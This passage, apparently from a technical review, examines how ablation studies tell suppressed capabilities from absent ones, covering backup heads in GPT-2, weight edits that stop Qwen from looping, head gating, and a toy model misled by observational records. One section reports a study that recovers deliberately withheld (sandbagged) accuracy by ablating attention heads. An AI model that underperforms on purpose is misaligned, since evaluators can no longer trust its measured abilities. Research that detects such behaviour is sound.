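Gong and colleagues score each ranking by its ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. On GPT-2 small, ranking by growth reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating each head alone. The best rival that uses only the intact model reached 0.665, and the best that uses only the model without its name movers reached 0.779. (These figures come from the revised preprint. An earlier version gave 0.91 for the method, 0.33 for single ablations and 0.82 for the best rival.)

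An ROC-AUC of 0.941 still leaves room for mistakes, because there are 133 other heads and only eight known backups. On average, about eight of those other heads rank above a given backup. The top eight heads include four of the known backups, and the top 20 include six. Some of the apparent mistakes may be unlabelled backups, since the known eight explain only half of the compensation.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without its name movers, rather than from this formula. Gong and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to the best competing method on the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of ablation effects, and its score rose from 0.665 to 0.938. Another method ranks heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers. It needs no ablation and reached 0.93.

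The labels risk circularity because researchers originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Ranking by growth reached 0.983 on this set, while single ablations reached 0.444. When Gong and colleagues also froze the normalisation step at its intact values, the backups kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling does not explain the result.

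The method's results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. One name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. Random sets that did as much damage as the name movers gave 0.43, which is no better than guessing. A researcher who starts from the wrong heads can get a ranking that is uninformative about backups for the task.

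Gong and colleagues tested whether the top eight heads help sustain the answer when the name movers are ablated. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from the intact run, so that the heads could not respond to the ablation. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90 units, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though results varied widely between random sets. The top eight heads' response to the ablation therefore helps preserve the answer.

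The evidence that they are the right eight heads is weaker. When Gong and colleagues ablated them together with the name movers, the preference differed by 0.99 units on average from its value after ablating the known backups instead. When they used random heads, the difference was not much larger, at 1.24. Across individual heads, the rank correlation between growth and the repair a head provides was only about 0.20 for the name movers. The ranking is more useful for identifying candidate heads than for determining the role of any one head.

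No other model has a labelled set of backups, so the tests on eight larger or differently built models used another behaviour. Gong and colleagues gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy. This prediction relies on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The researchers ablated the four main induction heads and the ten heads that ranked highest by growth. In all eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the same four heads and ten random ones.

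However, simpler choices often worked as well. In three of the eight models, adding the next-strongest induction heads did more damage, and the gradient-based alternative had a slightly higher average factor across model families (6.9 against 6.7). The method had no clear advantage, perhaps because induction heads already active in the intact model are easy to find without it.

### When an easier rule keeps the answer right

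An answer that survives ablation may also come from a different rule that gives the same answer as the one under test. This probably happened in an experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that a newcomer to the field described in a forum post. The experiment used two prompts about a man with four fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango". The first prompt counts off "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1", so the missing fruit is Mango. The second counts off Peach, Mango and Grape, so the missing fruit is Orange.

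The author set all 16 attention heads in layer 12 to zero. On the first prompt, the model kept 92.6% of its preference for Mango over Orange. On the second, its preference for Orange fell from 10.72 units to a near tie, with the two fruits 0.08 units apart. The author concludes that the computation has backups on the first prompt and that altering the prompt removes them.

A simpler explanation is that the model can answer the first prompt without working out which fruit is missing. That prompt gives the fruits in the same order as the original list, so a model that merely continues the list will say Mango. On the second prompt, continuing the list after "Grape and" also gives Mango, which is wrong. The first prompt would then work like an agreement item and the second like a conflict item, and the model would need layer 12 only when continuing the list gives the wrong answer. One pair of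 prompts isn't enough to confirm or rule this out. A better test would vary the order of both lists and the missing fruit, then check whether the ablated model's errors follow the list order.

The same post also describes two heads that seem to depend on each other rather than act as backups. Patching head 4 of layer 12 from the first prompt into the second moved the score 17.2% of the way towards its value on the first prompt, and patching head 9 did the same. Patching both moved it 74.8% of the way, more than twice the sum. If the two heads could stand in for each other, patching both should achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, because the second would add little to the first.

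### Circuits that need every part

The difference is easiest to see in a circuit with two parts, A and B. In this example, 1 means the capability works and 0 means it fails.

| Working parts | A and B can replace each other | The circuit needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If parts A and B can replace each other, ablating either one alone does no damage and ablating both does damage of 1, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups show this pattern. If the circuit needs both parts, ablating either or both does damage of 1, so the joint damage is less than the sum. Growth is also positive if B is a backup, because ablating B does more damage once A is gone, and negative if B needed A to work, because ablating B then does no damage.

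*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, July 2026), a single-author preprint, reports circuits in Pythia models that need every part. Across seven capabilities and three model sizes, ablating one part left a median of 17% of the capability, while ablating a random head outside the circuit left 100%. Dong predicts that 50 to 83% would remain if each part earned partial credit. That range matches what would remain if every part contributed equally, which is 50% in a circuit of two parts and 83% in a circuit of six. All 32 cases that could distinguish partial credit from a need for every part went against partial credit.

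Dong's definition of a part makes this result less surprising. A component counts as a part only if ablating it alone destroys the capability just after it has formed in training. A head with a good backup would fail that test. Judging by the finished model, none of GPT-2 small's name movers would qualify, because their three separate effects add up to only 0.30 of 2.57 units. The median of 17% is therefore evidence that some heads have no effective backup, but it doesn't show how common such heads are or whether backups develop later in training.

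Dong also trained small networks on a task that by design needs every part. The network reads a row of random bits and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. If the three relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". A network that reads only the first two is right 50% of the time, the same as one that reads none of them, because the third bit decides the answer and is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

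A circuit that lacks one part behaves like an absent capability. The remaining parts may work perfectly, but the output doesn't show it, and removing interference elsewhere in the model can't bring out the right answer. Strictly speaking, the capability is absent from the ablated model, since no working mechanism is left. The intact model may still have had it, because the ablation may have removed the missing part.

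Further training can reveal a difference that a model's answers don't show. Dong built some of the circuit's parts in advance, then trained the networks on the full task and recorded how long they took. Networks that lacked three parts needed a median of 4,550 steps when the full circuit had three parts, 6,225 when it had four and 5,412 when it had five. Training time depended mainly on how many parts were missing, not on the circuit's size. When the networks started with no parts, training time rose about 13-fold from two-part to five-part circuits. If language models behave similarly, one that quickly relearns a capability after an ablation probably still had most of the circuit. A controlled toy task provides limited evidence for this, because parts of a language model's circuit can also be useful for other tasks.

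### What survival and loss prove after a search for backups

If a capability survives an ablation and the test items can't be solved with easier rules, the ablated model must still have a working mechanism for it. The ablated heads may still have contributed to the capability before the ablation. If a search then finds heads whose effects have grown, and ablating them along with the original set removes the capability, then the capability depended on the two sets together. This test still needs matched controls, because a larger ablation also does more arbitrary damage.

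If the capability also survives the joint ablation, the search may have missed some backups, or the original heads may never have mattered. A search over attention heads, for example, won't find a backup in an MLP layer. A search that finds no backups is therefore weaker evidence than one that does, especially if the researcher was unsure about the original heads.

If ablating a single head removes a capability, no backup fully compensated for that head on the items tested. With the usual controls for general damage, this shows that the model needed the head. The loss is also evidence that the capability was not absent from the start, since the intact model displayed it. This reasoning does not apply to a suspected hidden skill that the intact model never displayed, because there are no correct answers for the ablation to remove.

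When a habit hides a skill, backup heads for the habit matter as much as backup heads for the skill. Suppose a model answers interventional questions by association, and a tester ablates three heads that seem to produce the associational answer. If the model still follows the association, the test doesn't yet show whether it can reason causally, because backup heads may be sustaining the habit. The tester can treat the three heads as the primary set, search for heads that contribute more to the associational answer after the ablation, and ablate those too. If the model then answered the conflict items correctly and still got the agreement items right, that would be evidence of a suppressed capability.

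Ablating more and more heads until the habit disappears increases the risk of removing a part that the skill needs. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with the eight heads that the rival gradient-based method ranked highest. Accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 71% when they ablated the name movers and the known backups, but the model's predictions on unrelated text also changed about five times as much.

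## Small edits that restore a capability

Damage to a model seldom makes it much better at a task. If performance rises sharply after researchers remove or weaken something, the likeliest explanation is that the removed part was holding the capability back. Xu's result with Pythia, which answered questions about cities much better without five of its heads, is one example. Such gains are the strongest evidence of suppression, but an edit that changes weights could also have added the skill, so they need checking too. (Transplanting activations or changing the evidence in a prompt can also restore behaviour.)

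### A weight edit that stopped a model from looping

The best-known case is *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), in which Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT had GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 800 million parameters. The researchers call the work a blog post, not a paper, as Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

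Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on maths problems it often repeated the same passage until it hit the 32,768-token limit. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra could read and change Qwen's weights in a Python environment, and it had up to 50 rounds of running Qwen on practice problems from the training sets of two maths benchmarks. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, without gradient-based training.

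| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Astra edited the weights to weaken one direction in two layers, whereas a circuit ablation would have disabled a component. It did not have to find the components that do the maths, so the result is evidence about whether Qwen has the capability but not about where the capability is.

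The last row of the table accounts for most of the gain. The share of answers that Qwen finished rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share it got right rose by about 40. Roughly two-thirds of the additional finished answers were therefore correct. A model that doesn't finish its answer usually scores zero, even if it can solve the problem.

Astra had no such success with Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Gemma's best MATH-500 score after editing was 7.7%, up from 6.8%, a difference that could easily be chance on 500 problems. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could fix. If Astra's edits had added mathematical skill to Qwen, they should have been able to do the same for Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve. The comparison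 is only suggestive, though, because Gemma is about a third of Qwen's size and may be harder to edit for other reasons.

### Getting the answers without the edit

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), an outside replication with Claude, provides more direct evidence that Qwen already had the skill, because the unedited weights produced some right answers. It first reproduced the starting point at a temperature of 0.6, where the model scored 7.8% on MATH-500 and 92.2% of its answers reached the token limit. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and more randomness makes it easier to leave a loop. At a temperature of 1.0, the same unedited model scored 19.6%, and 80.4% of its answers reached the limit.

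In both runs, the number of right answers equals the number of finished answers. If an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong, every answer the unedited model finished was right, although it probably finished mostly the easy problems. The looping also depends on whether written reasoning is switched on. With it off, none of 256 answers hit the limit.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) cite an outside analysis which found that the gain from the Qwen edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Their three-day replication at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced the MIT team's main results on small networks, but they did not rerun the Qwen edit.

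Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, a single-author preprint, improved the same Qwen model with a formula and no AI editor. Qwen ends its reasoning with a closing marker and then gives its answer. Its score for that marker is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final state of the residual stream and $w$ is the marker's own row of weights. In simplified form, the main part of Yao's edit is

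$$w \rightarrow w + \gamma d .$$

Here $d$ is the part of the model's typical state during repetition that is missing from its typical state early in a solution or after the final answer, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit raises the marker's score when the model is repeating itself and has little effect while it is making progress.

Yao's edit raised accuracy from 14.1% to 52.3% on 128 GSM8K problems and from 9.6% to 29.6% on 125 MATH-500 problems. The row that Yao changed affects only when the model stops reasoning, so it cannot contain a method for solving equations. The result is therefore better evidence that the model already had the capability than the MIT edit, which changed what two layers add to the residual stream at every token. However, Yao's test does not closely repeat the MIT one, and it allowed only 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and 1,408 on MATH-500, so some of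 the gain may come from ending reasoning that was long but not stuck.

### Whether a small edit could add a skill

A small edit has room for a new skill, or at least a simple one. The edit's size is therefore not convincing evidence on its own that the model already had the mathematical ability, though the usual argument is that 0.016% of the weights is too little to hold a new one. At 16 bits each, those 131,072 weights take up about 262 kilobytes, as much as the text of a short novel. Astra has also written whole networks that play the video game Breakout, and Goworek and colleagues report that one of them scored 517 with only 815 non-zero weights.

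Counting the changed weights is also a poor measure of how much an edit does. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes three separate maths edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B, all to the matrix through which the MLP in layer 23 writes to the stream. One changed 1,023 weights, all belonging to a single neuron. The reruns changed 1,037,572 and 1,981,083. Yet the first rerun has a very simple form,

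$$W' a = W a - 0.1\,(v \cdot a)\,u ,$$

where $a$ is the list of the layer's neuron activations and $W$ is the original matrix. The edit measures how strongly one pattern $v$ is present in the activations and subtracts a matching amount of one direction $u$. The two lists $v$ and $u$ contain 4,608 numbers between them, which fully determine the million changes. An operation like this can weaken a habit, but it is hard to see how it could supply the varied steps that competition problems need.

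Yao proves that an edit to one layer that leaves the earlier layers alone can only recombine the features those layers already compute. If two questions produce identical features at that point, no edit to the layer can make its outputs for them differ. But recombining existing features can produce a new ability. Yao used correctly labeled examples to calculate an edit to the output weights of Qwen3-8B that raised its average accuracy on three text-classification tests from 77.7% to 88.3%. The model presumably already had the relevant information, but some of the gain may have come from the edit adding a missing connection between that information and the required answer. By the definition used here, a capability that lacked this connection was absent, not suppressed.

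*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs written by a language model added new capabilities to trained networks by editing their weights without gradients, in tasks that included language and navigation. If that holds up, a gain after a gradient-free edit doesn't by itself prove that the network already had the skill.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) report a case that is harder to classify. They gave frontier models worked examples of a task and had them edit a weaker model to do the task without examples in the prompt. In most runs, the frontier models measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's residual stream and wrote that shift into its weights. The results matched fine-tuning on the same examples. The weaker model could often do the task beforehand if the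 examples were in its prompt, so to that extent the edit released a capability that had depended on context, even though it looks like new learning. The edited models also did worse when the wording changed, so part of what was written into the weights was tied to one prompt format.

The size of an edit is therefore less informative than what the edit does and how far its effects extend. Adding skills to language models this way also seems difficult so far. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave frontier models 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights, and found that the models could write small control networks but could not yet patch language models. Qwen's loops may have been unusually easy to fix.

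### Search effort, held-out tasks and random edits

One way a long search can mislead is through luck. If an editor tried 50 useless edits on Qwen, whose true success rate is 7.9%, and scored each on a fresh set of 500 problems, the best edit would score about 2.7 points too high on average. Luck of this size could explain Gemma's gain of 0.9 points but not Qwen's gain of 40, and Astra practised on problems from outside the test sets anyway.

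The other risk is that a search with enough feedback amounts to training. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may have come from search rather than understanding. For judging whether the model already had the capability, how much information about solving maths problems passed into the weights matters much more than whether Astra understood them. Fifty rounds is little feedback compared with ordinary training, but Astra is good at maths and could in principle have contributed its own knowledge, whereas Yao's formula had no such source of knowledge.

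Held-out tasks help here because a new skill should improve the tasks it applies to, while removing a general obstacle should improve unrelated tasks as well. Astra practised on maths, yet Qwen's score for following instructions tripled. That gain would come from stopping the model from looping, not from teaching it algebra. Yao found similar transfer in DeepSeek-R1-0528-8B. An edit calculated from eight maths solutions brought its score on HumanEval, a programming test, to 84.2% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 35.4% for the unedited model with a slightly higher limit. But the result depends on the choice of solutions. When Yao repeated the calculation with five different sets of eight, two of the edits failed a validation check and the other three averaged 75.4%.

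An edit can also fail on new problems from the task it was meant to improve. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed an edit to stop a heavily pruned model from looping. The edit removed the directions that four attention heads wrote most strongly during loops. On held-out problems, accuracy fell by 4.8 points (confidence interval −12.9 to +3.2). A penalty on repeated tokens, which leaves the weights unchanged, looked more promising. The model solved 86 development problems with the penalty and 71 without it.

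The last check is a matched random edit, which changes the same number of weights in the same layers by the same amount, but in a random direction. If random edits also broke the loops, the direction Astra found would not be special, although the gain could still come from releasing a suppressed capability. Strengthening the direction is also a useful test, because it should make the loops more frequent.

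Yao ran a related control with MeZO, a method that tries random changes to the weights and then moves the weights in whichever direction helps. With the same amount of computation as the formula, MeZO left the small Qwen model at 10.9% on GSM8K and 8.8% on MATH-500, slightly below the unedited scores. That much undirected search did not fix the loops, let alone teach the model maths.

### Gates that find interfering heads

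Switching heads off gives less opportunity to add a skill than rewriting weights does. But the heads that interfere are hard to find, because a model has hundreds of heads and far too many combinations to test. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) searches over all the heads at once. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, before the output projection. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 ablates it.

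The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the gates, to make the right answers in a dataset more probable. A gate can end up near 1 for two reasons, however. The head may be useful, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushes its gate down. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues add a second term to the quantity they minimise:

$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{right answer}) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h) .$$

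The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate $g_h$ of head $h$, and a cap keeps this term from outweighing the first. A positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from that point once with a positive $\lambda$ and once with a negative $\lambda$, which gives each head two values, $g^+$ and $g^-$. Both values stay high for a helpful head and low for an interfering head, while the gate of an irrelevant head follows the sign of $\lambda$.

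Three imaginary heads would get the following scores.

| Head | $g^+$ | $g^-$ | Helpful: $g^-$ | Interfering: $1 - g^+$ | Irrelevant: $g^+(1 - g^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using maths, grammar and common-sense questions. After fitting the gates, they compared each model with the highest-scoring heads fully on and fully off. Switching off interfering heads raised the log-probability of the right response until none were left. Switching off helpful heads lowered it, and switching off irrelevant heads made almost no difference.

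This is weaker evidence of a released capability than Qwen's gain, because log-probability can rise without any wrong answer becoming right. On the maths questions, the target is a long response, so the gain might partly come from matching the dataset's style. The search also selected gates for higher log-probability, so measuring it again mostly confirms that the search worked. To show that the gates release a capability, a tester would need to fit them on some questions and count correct answers on others.

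Few heads interfere consistently. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times from different random starting points. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but no more than 1.3% did so in all ten. A head's role seems to depend on which other heads are active, so a head that appears to suppress causal reasoning in one run may not do so in the next.

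### Recovering accuracy that a model withholds

In the cases so far, researchers had to infer that the capability was present. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, started with models known to have it. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to compare each model's honest performance with its deliberate underperformance, keeping the weights the same. The honest scores show what each model can do, so the experiment tests whether ablation can bring out that capability when the model is underperforming. The four models, from Mistral, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS, have between 20 and 70 billion parameters, far more than most others discussed here.

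To choose the heads, Niyigaba and colleagues recorded every head's output on 400 questions in each condition. They linked heads whose outputs varied together across the questions, kept the strongest 25% of links, and sorted the heads into densely linked groups. When the model underperformed, heads had fewer links within their groups on average. The researchers picked the small percentage of heads that had lost the most of these links and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

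The amount of accuracy recovered varied between models. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the recovery from their chosen heads with the recovery from three kinds of random head sets of the same size, drawing 20 sets of each kind. The first kind was drawn from anywhere in the model, the second had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, and the third matched the chosen heads' number of links. They repeated the test with four ways of forming the groups, for 16 combinations of model and method. In all 16, the chosen heads recovered more accuracy than the average for each kind of random set. The largest fall in honest accuracy was 1.25 points.

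The controls make it unlikely that disabling a few arbitrary heads would have worked as well. But the 16 results are not independent, because they come from only four models. Beating the average of 20 random sets is also easier than beating all 20.

The final accuracy matters as well as the size of the increase. Random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%. If a model avoids right answers so consistently that it scores 5%, an ablation that only made its answers random would raise the score by 20 points without restoring any capability. Random answering can't explain a score well above 25% with honest accuracy almost unchanged.

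This way of choosing heads works only if the model already shows the capability in some condition, because researchers need to see which heads behave differently when it is missing. A tester who suspects that a small model has a causal skill it has never displayed therefore can't use this method.

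## A model that ignores interventional evidence it can use

Niyigaba and colleagues could look for withheld accuracy only because their models had already displayed it. A researcher who trains a small model from scratch has another option, which is to control both the evidence the model learns from and the evidence in its prompt. Xining Xun did this in the July 2026 preprint *Evidence-Type Competition*. (Xun is not the Xu who ablated heads in Pythia and OLMo.)

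Xun trained a transformer with 25.7 million parameters on artificial worlds. In the worlds used for testing, two quantities tend to move in opposite directions, although raising the first raises the second. When the prompt contains both passive observations of a world and the results of experiments on it, the model usually gets the direction of the effect wrong or finds no effect. When Xun deletes the observations from the prompt, the model usually gets the direction right.

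### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group of a population reverses when the groups are combined. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) illustrates this with the success rates of two treatments for kidney stones.

| Stone size | Open surgery | Surgery through a small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
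| 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better than the puncture operation on both small and large stones but worse overall, because stone size confounded the comparison. Small stones are easier to remove, and about three-quarters of patients with small stones had the puncture operation, while about three-quarters of those with large stones had open surgery.

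The associational question is how likely success is for a patient who had the puncture operation, which is 82.6%. The interventional question is what the success rate would be if every patient had it. Small stones made up 51% of the cases, so if stone size is the only confounder, the rate would be 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8%, or 77.9%. The same calculation for open surgery gives 83.3%, which reverses the ranking of the two operations.

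This correction requires knowing the size of each patient's stones. In Xun's worlds the confounder is hidden, so the model can't separate the groups. An experiment still gives the right answer on average, because setting a quantity directly removes the confounder's influence on it.

### Two kinds of record

A simplified version of one of these worlds has a hidden cause $Z$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Left alone, $X$ equals $Z$, and

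$$Y = X - 2Z .$$

An observer sees either $X = 1$ with $Y = -1$, or $X = -1$ with $Y = 1$, and concludes that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. An experimenter who sets $X$ to 1 gets a $Y$ of −1 or 3, depending on $Z$, for an average of 1. Setting $X$ to −1 gives 1 or −3, for an average of −1, so raising $X$ raises $Y$.

Xun's worlds are noisier and have 5 to 12 variables, with both linear and nonlinear relationships. In all 50 test worlds, the observed correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is negative but the causal effect is positive. The model trained on freshly generated worlds throughout, so it could not memorise them.

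A prompt contains a few records of one world, followed by a query. An observational record lists the values of all the variables in one undisturbed sample. An interventional record gives the value the experimenter set $X$ to and the values the variables then took. The query is for the value of $Y$ when $X$ is set to a given number. Prompts are written in a vocabulary of 41 tokens, not in English.

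### Correct, flat and reversed slopes

For each world, Xun queries the model at $X$ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and fits a straight line to the five predictions. For these five values, the slope of the line is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_x x\,\hat{Y}_x}{2.5},$$

where $\hat{Y}_x$ is the prediction for $X = x$. If the predictions are 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.10, the slope is −0.1. Dividing it by the true slope gives the slope ratio. A ratio of 1 means an effect of the right size, 0 means no effect, and a negative ratio means an effect in the wrong direction.

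Xun counts a world as correct if the slope is above 0.05, reversed if it is below −0.05, and flat if it is in between. Redirected output appears here as a reversed slope, since the predictions still depend on $X$ but follow the observed correlation. A flat slope may come from constant or scattered output, and the slope alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Even a perfect reader of the interventional records would sometimes get the sign wrong, because each record is a single random draw. In the simplified world, suppose the reader gets one record at $X = 1$ and one at $X = -1$. A quarter of the time, these show $Y = -1$ and $Y = 1$ respectively, so the line through them slopes down, which is the wrong sign.

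Xun simulated such a reader on the real test worlds and found that it got the sign wrong 26% of the time with a single set of records per query. A tester who ran each query once could therefore mistake chance errors for a systematic reversal. Repeating each query with fresh sets of records and averaging the predictions before fitting the line reduced the error rate to 17% with two sets, 12% with four and 9% with eight. Xun used eight sets for the main comparison, so even a perfect reader would be expected to get the sign wrong in 4 or 5 of the 50 worlds.

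### Results over 50 worlds

Xun trained a separate model for each row of the table and tested it on the kind of prompt it had trained on.

| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.288 |
| Mixed (four observational, two interventional) | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.092 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 | +0.418 |
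| Interventional only, harder training worlds | 40 | 6 | 4 | +0.482 |

The four reversals with interventional records alone are no more than we would expect from the noise floor, but the 19 with mixed records are far more. A reader with a 9% error rate would produce that many only about once in 40 million tests.

The observational-only model can't be ignoring interventional evidence, because its prompts contain none. With the confounder hidden, its records are compatible with an effect in either direction, so the best it can do is rely on what was usual in training. This can work well in other settings. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports accurate predictions of interventions from observational data alone, using networks trained on a wide variety of synthetic causal structures. Xun, however, chose test worlds in which the usual reading of a correlation is wrong.

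The mixed model is the one that might be suppressing a capability, because its prompts contain evidence of the true direction. Its errors are also stable across training runs. Xun trained it three times from different random starting points and got almost the same counts each time. Xun also compared two of these runs world by world, and all 11 strong reversals that could be measured in both runs appeared in both.

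Relying on observational records works for most training queries, because only a small share of the variable pairs in a training world are confounded and the observed correlation usually gives the right direction. In one of the three runs, the slope ratio fell from +0.17 to −0.27 over the four evaluations after step 12,000 of 20,000. The model seems to have responded in the right direction at first and then switched to relying on the observed correlation.

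Training on more interventional data did not prevent this. In an earlier series of models with observational prompts, Xun raised the share of interventional training samples from 0 to 100%. The predicted effects grew, with the average size of the slope rising from 0.169 to 0.384, but their direction remained wrong.

### Deleting the observational records

The rows of the table differ in both training and prompt, so either could be causing the reversals. To find out which, Xun deleted the observational records from the trained mixed model's prompts without changing any weights. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, with an average slope ratio of +0.56. The interventional-only model scored +0.55 on the same worlds.

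The weights that had produced reversed answers could therefore also produce correct ones, which fits the definition of a suppressed capability. But the sample is small, and 7 out of 9 worlds is compatible with a true success rate between about 45% and 94%. Xun gives the starting point as −0.09, which matches the average over all 50 worlds, so the figures before and after the deletion may not cover the same worlds.

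Adding interventional records worked less well than deleting observational ones. With four interventional records instead of two and the observational records still in place, the model was correct in 4 of 8 worlds and reversed in 2. Xun reports that the 50-world test gave identical results with two and with four interventional records, including the average ratio to three decimal places. Doubling the evidence should shift at least a few slopes, so a replication should check that the change in the number of records took effect.

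Xun also tried the opposite experiment, adding observational records to the prompts of the interventional-only model, but none of the model's answers were readable because it had never seen records in that format.

### Answers go flat before they reverse

If the observational records are responsible, their number should matter. Xun gave the mixed model four interventional records and one, two or four observational ones. The table covers the 37 worlds in which the model gave readable answers in all three conditions.

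| Result | One observational record | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct worlds | 31 | 22 | 17 |
| Flat worlds | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Reversed worlds | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Average slope ratio | +0.472 | +0.204 | +0.037 |

One observational record did little harm. Across all 50 worlds, not only these 37, the model was correct in 39, which is much better evidence of release than the nine worlds in the deletion test. With two records, most of the lost answers went flat, and with four, many reversed. An attempt with eight records failed because only 16% of the answers were readable.

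We would expect this order if the two kinds of evidence pull the slope in opposite directions. Suppose that in one world the interventional records contribute +0.50 to the slope and each observational record contributes −0.24. The slope is then +0.26 with one observational record, +0.02 with two and −0.46 with four. With two, the model gives almost the same answer for every value of $X$, although it is still using the interventional evidence. A tester who tried only that prompt might conclude that the capability was absent. Varying the strength of the interference, and not only switching it on or off, helps guard against this mistake.

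To find out what makes observational records interfere, Xun next kept four of them in the prompt and changed their numbers. This comparison covers 33 worlds.

| Contents of the four observational records | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True observations of the world | 16 | 8 | 9 | +0.059 |
| Observations of a different world | 21 | 6 | 6 | +0.192 |
| Scrambled values, with no correlations left | 20 | 8 | 5 | +0.203 |
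| Zeros | 25 | 7 | 1 | +0.378 |

Replacing the observations with zeros keeps the format of the records but removes their content. The model did much better with the zeros than with the true observations, so the capability can be released without shortening the prompt or removing the format.

The two middle rows, in which the values were scrambled or the records were borrowed from another world, are harder to explain. Each change produced a little under half of the improvement in the slope ratio that zeroing the values did. If the model simply copied the direction of the observed correlation, scrambling should have helped as much as zeroing. Realistic numbers therefore seem to interfere somewhat even if they carry no relevant correlation. The true correlations apparently add to the interference, but with 33 worlds the difference could be chance ($p$ of 0.07 to 0.08).

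### Patching finds the positions but not the heads

Ablation studies usually look for the components behind an effect, and Xun did so with activation patching. For each reversed world, Xun ran the mixed model once with the true observational records and once with zeros in their place. Xun then copied activations from the zeros run into the run with true records and measured how much of the release came with them:

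$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{zeros}} - s_{\text{true}}} .$$

Each $s$ is the slope under the corresponding condition. If the slope is −0.3 with true records, +0.3 with zeros and +0.15 after the patch, $R$ is 0.75.

The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Copying the residual stream at the positions of the observational records gave the following results in the first trained model.

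| Layer | $R$ at the observational positions |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.000 |

Patching all the other positions gave at most 0.36. A second trained model showed the same pattern, with values of at least 0.94 at the observational positions in layers 0 through 6.

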